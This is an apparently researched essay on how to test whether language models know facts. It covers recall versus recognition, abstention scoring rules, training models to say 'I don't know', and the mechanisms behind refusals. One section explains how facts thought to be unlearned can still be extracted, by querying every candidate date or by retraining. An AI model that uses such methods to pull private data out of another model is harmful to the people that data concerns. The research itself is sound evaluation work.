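If he was right, people who say "don't know" should do well when pressed to answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007), in *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys*, asked such people for their best guess, and they did no better than chance. Robert Luskin and John Bullock discouraged "don't know" answers in two national survey experiments. This made the public look slightly better informed on open questions, but the improvement on closed questions was spurious. The blog post *Don't Know Means, Apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their advice that anyone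 looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" should look elsewhere.

A few people do answer "don't know" when they know the answer. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, a supplement to a paper on a statistical model of guessing, draws on earlier studies to put the share at roughly 3% of those who know the answer to a closed question. The share also depends on who takes part. In *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, Brown and Pope (2021) got the same result as Luskin and Bullock on two online platforms, but found that people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, did hide knowledge behind "don't know". They think these workers had learned to avoid errors because they were used to quality checks.

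This evidence counts against Mondak's view of voters, but it has little bearing on most of the recall failures described so far. When models failed to recall the Wikipedia facts, they usually gave wrong answers rather than refusing to answer. The closer comparison is with how people do on open questions versus closed ones.

The difference between recall and recognition scores can look larger than it is. In a large US election survey in 2000, only 8% of people gave William Rehnquist's exact job, chief justice of the United States. In a different survey in 2003, 63% picked his name when asked who the chief justice was. But another 25% had given nearly correct answers in 2000, and people had to recall the job from the name in that survey, whereas in 2003 they had to pick the name from the job.

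Bullock and Rader made a fairer comparison in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2022). They asked 1,961 American adults the same questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate, either in open form or with three or five options plus "don't know". On the question about the chief justice, John Roberts, the easy wrong options were obscure figures such as Homer Stille Cummings. The hard ones included Earl Warren, an earlier chief justice, and Antonin Scalia, who had served alongside Roberts.

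Five hard options raised the share of right answers by 6 points over the open questions, and three easy options raised it by 35. Blind guessing among five options can add at most 20 points, so it could explain the entire 6-point gain. Guessing among three can add at most about 33, so the easy options must also have helped in another way, perhaps because the right answer was often the only familiar one.

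Weak distractors can't fully explain the gap between recognition and free recall in language models. Defenders of recognition can reply that a proper test uses hard distractors, which remove most of the gap for people. But when GPT-4o was tested on who wrote little-cited papers, a large gap remained even when the wrong lists contained real collaborators, although naming every author is also much harder than naming one judge.

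A deeper objection is that storing information isn't the same as knowing it. Of the five definitions of knowledge, the one that counts whatever a model has stored was the least popular in both groups. A defender of recognition tests can answer that recognition involves more than storage, because the model has to use the information to choose an answer.

### Success in every format

A model is unlikely to pass by luck if it must answer many questions correctly. A model that knows nothing about a fact but has a one in four chance of guessing each answer will get four independent questions right only 0.4% of the time. Calderon and colleagues defend their four-question rule differently, arguing that someone who knows a fact should still know it when the wording or direction of the question changes. A stricter rule would also require correct answers to multiple-choice and verification questions.

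If a model must pass every question to be credited with a fact, extra questions can only lower its score, as with the pass rules for the Wikipedia facts. A model that passes each of twenty independent questions 95% of the time will pass all twenty for only 36% of facts. A tester who keeps adding questions can make almost any model appear to know very little.

The first definition in the table is the most extreme case, since it says that knowing a statement requires believing everything that follows from it. To know the basic rules of arithmetic, a person would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. Nobody does, so by this definition nobody would know any arithmetic.

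Fierro and colleagues used a small version of this definition to test whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By the first definition, the model therefore doesn't know that they are. When the researchers asked it to explain its answer step by step, it correctly described platypuses as mammals that lack some of the usual features, so it does know by the definition that requires a justification.

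The contradiction may come more from the question than from the model. "Do mammals lay eggs?" is ambiguous, and "no" is a reasonable answer if it means "Do mammals generally lay eggs?" The questions were also all verification questions, so the example doesn't show whether the model could produce the fact itself.

One way to save the strict criterion is to test only relevant consequences and accept a few errors among them, as the last definition in the table does. By that definition, Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals. But someone has to decide which consequences are relevant. A zoologist may need to know which mammals lay eggs, while a child sorting animal pictures doesn't, so the strict criterion then depends on what people want to do with the fact.

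### Knowledge by degrees

Many test results come in degrees before anyone sets a pass mark. For example, a model may answer correctly in three of eight replies, or in seven. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as a matter of degree, measured by K, and always relative to a method of scoring answers, so on their account it makes no sense to ask how well a model knows a fact without naming that method.

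Surveys of people also suggest that "don't know" marks one end of a scale. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) covers 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were of their answers. This result applies to groups, though, and an individual who says "don't know" may be anywhere from slightly unsure to completely ignorant.

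Some philosophers think the standard for knowing also depends on the situation. In an example from Keith DeRose, a man remembers that his bank was open on a recent Saturday and says he knows it will be open this Saturday. When his wife points out that an important cheque will bounce if he is wrong, he says that he doesn't know and had better check. His evidence is the same, but DeRose holds that he is right both times, because the standard for using the word "know" is higher when more is at stake.

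If there is no fixed boundary, developers can choose whichever test makes their model look best. Bullock and Rader show that a survey could report that 39% of people knew the answers on average, or that 68% did, by asking the same questions with different answer options. They conclude that no single question justifies a claim that some percentage of people know a fact, and recommend asking several versions of it. Naming the test alongside the score would also help, since "62% of facts recalled in all four open questions" leaves less room to exaggerate what the model knows than "62% known".

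A single scale of knowledge would not settle which test should decide either. One model can score higher than another on free recall but lower on verification, and there is no set rate for converting points on one test into points on the other. The view that knowledge comes in degrees is therefore more convincing with a separate scale for each use.

### Three disputed facts

A model often meets one of these criteria for knowing a fact but not another, so people who use different criteria can disagree about whether it knows the fact. One simple way to find out why they disagree is to ask whether they still would if they had all the test results they wanted. If they would then agree, they were disagreeing about evidence. Otherwise, they mean different things by "know" or want different things from the model.

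The table applies each criterion to three facts. The first is who wrote a paper, which the model recognises against random names but not against real collaborators. The second is a birthday that the model gets right in one of eight replies. The third is a birthday that a developer tried to remove from the model. The model no longer produces this date but still recognises it against good distractors.

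| Criterion | Authors, recognised only against weak distractors | Birthday, right in one of eight replies | Birthday, supposedly removed but still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Recognition | Not known after the harder test | Undecided until someone runs a recognition test | Known |
| Every format | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Degree or use | Enough to exclude unlikely authors | Enough for someone who can check each date | Hidden from most users, but not from someone who tries every date |

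The result with random names alone might suggest that the model knows the authors, while free recall suggests that it doesn't. The harder recognition test settles this, because a model that can't tell the real authors from their colleagues hasn't shown that it recognises who wrote the paper.

One correct reply in eight is stronger evidence that a model knows a fact when the question has more plausible answers. A model that guesses evenly among ten plausible bands will name the right one at least once in eight replies 57% of the time. For a birthday, with 365 possible dates, the chance is 2%. But a tester who asked about 1,000 birthdays the model didn't know would still get at least one correct reply for about 22 of them, and could mistake these lucky guesses for weak memories.

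Drawing more replies would show whether the model is guessing at random or has a real one in eight chance of giving the right date. In another 200 replies, a model that guesses would be unlikely to give the right date more than once or twice, while a model with the one in eight chance would give it about 25 times. It would also help to know whether the date was in the training data, for the same reason that it matters whether Radford's examinee had ever learned his dates.

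Suppose the larger sample confirms that the model recalls the birth date correctly one time in eight, and the model also recognises the date reliably. Someone who goes by free recall will say that the model doesn't know the date, and someone who goes by recognition will say that it does. They agree about what the model will do and disagree only about what "know" means. A biographer who can check a birth register could use the model's answers as leads, but someone who asks once and believes the reply will usually be wrong.

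The removed birthday is a harder case because the choice of criterion can do harm. Developers may try to remove a fact from a model because it is private or dangerous, which is called unlearning. If free recall is the test, they succeed as soon as the model stops giving the date. Success is even easier under the strict criterion, since a developer could make a fact "unknown" by spoiling the answer to one wording of the question. A criterion meant to avoid overstating what a model knows is a poor guide to whether a secret is safe, which depends on whether *any* method can still extract it.

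Someone can use recognition to find a person's birthday by asking the model whether each of the 365 possible dates is correct. If the model accepts the true date 90% of the time and each false date 2% of the time, they will usually be left with the true date and about seven others. This wouldn't work for a long password, because there are too many possibilities to try.

A model that recognises the date may still not have retained it, because it might be relying on related information that the developer never tried to remove, such as a news report of the person's fortieth birthday party. Retraining offers another test of whether removed facts survive. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that couldn't be guessed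 from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since retraining can't have taught them those other facts, much of the information must have survived unlearning.

Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether the model "knows" the birthday, but the developer's choice of goal matters more. If the goal is only to stop a chatbot from mentioning the date in conversation, a free-recall test can show whether the developer has reached it. Keeping the date from someone prepared to try every possibility or retrain the model is harder, because the model must also fail tests that use those methods.

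## What each test implies for declining to answer

A chatbot that isn't sure of an answer can give it anyway or say "I don't know". To compare the two, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability q of being right, giving it scores on average

q − c(1 − q)

This is above 0, so the model should answer, when

q > c / (1 + c)

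| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Here q is the probability that the answer the model is about to give is correct. Suppose a model nearly always answers the Boardwalk question with "The Stone Roses", although it would confirm "Oasis" 95% of the time if someone suggested it. The model should abstain, because the answer it would give is almost certainly wrong and the 95% doesn't affect q.

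Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstention by setting c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". With no penalty, even a random guess at a birthday scores higher on average than abstaining, since it is right one time in 365.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for c. (For a threshold of 75% they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer, because each model can adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, a low penalty favors models that rarely decline to answer, and a high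 one favors those that often do.

### Scoring a thousand questions

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to a model in both formats, with these invented results.

| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | 600 | 30 |
| **Not recalled** | 250 | 120 |

When the model can't recall the right answer, it gives a wrong one unless it abstains. The next table compares three policies for deciding which of the open questions to answer.

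| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Score | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it recalls | 630 | 0 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| What it recognises | 600 | 250 | 600 − 250c | 350 | −150 |
| Everything | 630 | 370 | 630 − 370c | 260 | −480 |

Using recall to decide which questions to answer gives the best score, whatever the penalty c for a wrong answer. Using recognition instead produces 30 fewer right answers and 250 more wrong ones, and it scores worse than never answering once c exceeds 2.4. It still scores better than answering everything if c is above 0.25, because it avoids the 120 questions that the model fails on both tests.

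Only a tester with the answer key can sort the questions like this. When a user asks an open question, the model can't check whether it would recognise the right answer, because it hasn't been shown one. It also can't be certain whether it recalled its own answer or guessed it. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as how probable its answer is, whether it accepts that answer on a second look, or how familiar the names in the question are. The score of 630 is therefore an upper limit for a model that has to answer or abstain immediately.

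For the 250 facts that the model recognises but can't recall, it can try something else before answering or declining. It can think longer, which recovered 55 to 73% of the recall failures of GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro on Wikipedia facts. It can search, which may also help with the 120 facts it neither recalls nor recognises. Or it can ask the user for candidates. A user who remembers that the band was one of four can list them, which turns the open question into a recognition test.

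The model can't tell the 250 questions from the 120, so it would have to use the third option, thinking longer, on all 370. Suppose this finds the right answer to half of the 250, and we deduct 0.1 points per question for the time and computing. If the model abstains on the other 245 questions, it gains 125 points and loses 37, which raises its score from 630 to 718. If it answers those 245 wrongly and c is 1, its score falls to 473. Thinking longer therefore raises the score here only if the model decides again afterwards whether to answer.

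### Training a model to say "I don't know"

To train a model to abstain, developers need examples of questions it should decline, so they have to choose a test of what it knows. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the model each training question once. They label the question certain if the model's answer matches the reference and uncertain if it doesn't. They then fine-tune the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to those for certain questions and "I am unsure" to those for uncertain ones. In a variant, they replace the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty.

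When the questions are open, these labels record failures of free recall, so training on them teaches the model to say it is unsure of facts it has encoded. In the invented set, 370 questions would be labelled "unsure", and the model recognises the answer to 250 of them (68%).

The share of "unsure" labels that fall on encoded facts could be higher in a large model. GPT-5 failed the four-question test on 38.2% of the Wikipedia facts, and 33.7% of the facts were ones it failed but had encoded, so 88% of its "unsure" labels would fall on encoded facts. For the smallest Gemma model, the figure is 14%. Zhang and colleagues ask only one question per fact, which is easier to pass. If their questions followed the direction in which the article states the fact, roughly 63 to 77% of GPT-5's labels would still fall on encoded facts.

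These labels are sensible for a model that has to reply at once, since it earns no points for an encoded fact that it can't produce. They do more harm if the model can reason or search, because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" whenever its first attempt fails may stop without trying either. The labels can also become outdated during training. Because the training text includes the right answer, a model may learn a fact while also learning to say that it is unsure of it.

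Zhang and colleagues also trained on MMLU's four-option questions, where the labels are based on recognition instead of free recall. A model that guesses blindly would get the label "sure" on about a quarter of these questions.

The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, for the two larger of the three models tested. The scores are average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. ParaRel consists of short factual questions.

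| Test | LLaMA-7B, ordinary | LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning | LLaMA-13B, ordinary | LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 78.1 | 74.6 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 58.2 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 66.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in seven of these eight comparisons, but all the large gains are for the 13-billion-parameter model. In two of the four rows, that model did worse than the smaller one after ordinary fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues also report much higher accuracy on the questions their models answered. The original model was also accurate on those questions before any fine-tuning, which suggests that R-Tuning mostly taught the models which questions to answer.

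A second version of R-Tuning needs no answer key to decide which questions are uncertain. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten replies that give answer a. Ten identical replies give a u of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest u get the label "unsure". This version generally had a higher average precision than the first. It still labels a question "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. The fixed half is also arbitrary, since in the invented set it would put the label on at least 130 questions that the model can answer.

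*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, instead of an answer key, to estimate whether the answer is right. In the models it tests, this score separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.86. Fine-tuning then trains the model to say "I'm not sure" when the score is low and to keep its own answer when the score is high. This also trains the model to repeat its confident mistakes.

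For models that can search, the labels must also account for documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes one method that includes documents in the training prompts and trains the model to refuse when it lacks the knowledge even with retrieval.

Other developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method called TruthRL, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer to 1, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method is meant to let a single model follow different confidence targets.

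These methods score the replies the model gives during training, so nobody has to label the questions in advance. If the model recovers a fact by reasoning first, its answer is scored as correct. This should avoid much of the damage from outdated labels, although the criterion is still whether the model produces the right answer.

Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, which was used in training. At an unseen threshold of 30%, it should have answered more, but it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered 1%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%, so the model had learned to abstain in response to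 particular wordings. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it turned a loss at the unseen 75% threshold into a small gain.

### Checking an answer before giving it

A model can also write an answer without showing it to the user, judge whether it is right, and abstain if it judges the answer false. Recognition is useful in this kind of verification test because the model checks the answer that the user would get. An ordinary recognition test may instead show the model a right answer that it would never have produced.

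Suppose the check accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. If the model would otherwise give R right answers and W wrong ones, its score with the check is

aR − bcW

Checking improves the score if discarding right answers loses fewer points, (1 − a)R, than discarding wrong answers saves in penalties, (1 − b)cW.

The table gives an idea of the effect, using the rates that Davidson and colleagues measured on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. It applies them to the 630 right and 370 wrong answers in the invented set.

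| Model doing the check | Right answers kept | Wrong answers let through | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 370 | 260 | −480 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, low reasoning | 447 | 170 | 277 | −63 |
| GPT 5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 573 | 211 | 362 | −59 |
| GPT 5.4, low reasoning | 517 | 133 | 383 | 117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 517 | 63 | 454 | 328 |

Every check raises the score, but GPT 5.4 still approves more than a third of the wrong answers. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini keeps more of its right answers but also approves more wrong ones, so the extra reasoning helps only when the penalty for wrong answers is low.

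A model checking its own answers in real use could miss more errors than this. Davidson and colleagues wrote the false statements by changing the true figures slightly, while a self-check has to catch errors that were plausible enough for the model to produce. A model that gives the Boardwalk as the venue of The Stone Roses' debut will probably approve that answer too. But lottery numbers are unusually hard to judge, and many everyday errors should be easier to catch.

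Moon tested self-checking directly on 500 open questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first had to answer every question, and the models were right about 47% of the time on average. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, which produced a P(True) for each one. Moon adjusted these values to match how often answers with similar values had been right, and gave an answer only if its adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. The scores below are per 1,000 questions and are calculated from his averages.

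| Threshold | Penalty | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Score with the check | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 46% | 71% | 184 | About −50 |
| 75% | 3 | 17% | 82% | 48 | About −1,100 |
| 90% | 9 | 4% | 89% | 10 | About −4,300 |

A perfect check would score about 474 at every threshold. At the 50% threshold, the actual check withheld roughly three in ten right answers and allowed about a quarter of the wrong ones. At the 90% threshold, it did little better than always abstaining.

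Most of the benefit also depended on converting P(True) to realistic probabilities. With the raw P(True), the models lost 400 points per 1,000 questions at the 75% threshold, whereas abstaining on everything would have scored 0. The conversion also sometimes failed on new questions. When Moon based it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the models answered too often and again did worse than if they had always abstained. A developer who wants to use such a check therefore needs labelled answers to questions like those users will ask.

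The check may also help in other models. A less detailed test covered eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In seven of them, the check at the 75% threshold did better than simply offering "I abstain" as a reply.

### Recognising a name without recalling the fact

A model may lean towards answering or abstaining before it has written anything, depending on whether it recognises a name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* by asking Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

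They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One known-name component responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while an unknown-name component responded to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The same components distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name.

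To test whether these components affect the decision to answer, the researchers changed the components' strength while the model ran. When they turned up the unknown-name component, Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they turned up the known-name component, the model refused slightly less often and made up details about an invented player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name component from the model's weights reduced refusals much more.

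The changes were about twice the size of the hidden state, so they show that the components can control refusals but not how much they do so in ordinary use. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models. The researchers found the components in the base model, yet these components affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the later training taught the model to refuse partly by using a signal it already had.

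Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. By default, a circuit pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer, but features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit. The researchers suggest that the model can make up an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the circuit but the model doesn't know the fact that the user asked for.

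This could easily happen, because the signal is about the name rather than the fact the user asks for. If a model knows a player's team and birthplace, Ferrando and colleagues count his name as known, even if the user wants his date of birth and the model can't recall it. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, a name signal would probably help most with the 120 facts that the model neither recalls nor recognises, since many of them will involve unfamiliar names. It could make things worse for the 250 facts that the model recognises but can't recall, because the names are more likely to be familiar and the model would then answer incorrectly.

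On Koriat's account, the feeling of knowing in people has a similar weakness, because it depends on whatever fragments come to mind. The name signal is also a poor substitute for a recognition test, because a model that recognises the name "Oasis" may be unable to pick out the club where the band first played.

Other work suggests that models sometimes answer even when they hold information that indicates they shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models just before they began to reply. They compared each model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a refusal. The higher score matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The scores tended to favour answering less when questions were unanswerable, but the answer token still scored higher on 27% of those questions.

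Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to about 5% of the models' components. Those that push towards answering act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

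Most of the questions tested were unanswerable because nobody has a definite answer or because the prompt lacked the necessary text. The results may differ for questions that have an answer the model can't recall. Still, the results help explain why checking a finished answer is useful. The model's first inclination to answer forms before it has written the answer, so the check can use information that wasn't available then.

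### How the question changes the decision

Question format affects abstention much more than it would if models followed the scoring rule, under which format would matter only by changing the chance of being right. GPT 5.4 nano got none of Davidson and colleagues' open questions right and refused most of them on the less covered topics. It never refused a verification question, although it judged only 39% of the statements correctly. With a penalty of 1, it would lose an average of 0.22 points per statement, so abstaining would have been better there too. The verification prompts required a verdict of true or false, which may explain why none of the models declined.

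Moon measured how much explicitly offering the option to abstain affects how often models abstain. He told his 12 small models the scoring rule and the threshold, with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which they abstained.

| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
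| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also had more effect than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the rule at 75% led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

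With the extra line, the models were far too cautious at the 50% threshold. They answered only 7% of the questions and scored about 50 points per 1,000, compared with 184 for the self-check. Because they already abstained on more than 90% of questions, raising the threshold could have little effect. But four other models abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold still changed their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

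Moon then tested whether the models simply lacked a good estimate of their chances. He showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On his measure, where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a stated probability, but they still barely adjusted their abstentions on real questions.

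Confidence can still influence whether a model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it would abstain, and that it kept answering until its confidence fell below 38.6%. Under the scoring rule, that threshold would suit a penalty of about 0.63 points. The model therefore seems to have its own threshold, which is too low for uses where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Frontier models may also respond better to instructions than small ones do. Moon cites later work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, although at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

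In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as an option to true/false and multiple-choice questions. On the true/false questions, their three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On the multiple-choice questions, the models rarely chose it and accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

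Ling and colleagues conclude that the models abstained on questions they could answer. Without the option to abstain, the models got about 66% of those questions right. The chance correction puts the share they knew at about 32%. At 66% accuracy, the scoring rule favours abstaining once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.9. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable, although the models were not told of any penalty.

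The true/false and multiple-choice questions also differed in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. All the true/false questions asked whether a conclusion followed from given statements, and "unknown" is a natural answer when the statements neither prove nor contradict it. Most of the multiple-choice questions tested science and other exam knowledge. But one multiple-choice test, LogiQA, involves logical reasoning, and the models chose "Unknown" on only 4 to 7% of its questions, so subject may not explain the whole difference. The experiment would be more informative about stored facts if it used the same facts in both formats.

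In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote from research papers on the Arctic. In the first version, each question had the right answer, three wrong options and "I abstain from answering". In the second, a fourth wrong option replaced the right answer, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both versions three times.

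| Model | Abstained with the right answer present |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Three Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average. Astra had the largest increase, at 11.1 points, and only the increases for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correcting for testing eight models. High abstention rates therefore mostly reflected a general tendency to abstain, and only slightly a response to the missing answer.

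These were hard questions about particular findings, and a model that doesn't know the finding can't notice that the right option is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all of several runs. They took mathematics problems from MMLU-Pro, removed the right option and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. The nine models still chose a wrong option on 8.6 to 45.5% of the problems they had reliably solved. On a smaller set of questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time.

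Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points made little difference here either. This is weaker evidence than Moon's. A right answer earned 4 points, and if that reward stayed the same, the larger penalty raised the confidence needed to justify answering only from 11% to 33%, so a model that was sure of its choice had no reason to change it.

The instructions mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the problems it reliably solved when it was told only the penalties, and on 9.1% when it was also told that there might be no valid option. A chatbot that asks a user for candidate answers faces the same risk, since the user's list may not include the right one. Its developers could reduce that risk by telling the chatbot that this is possible.
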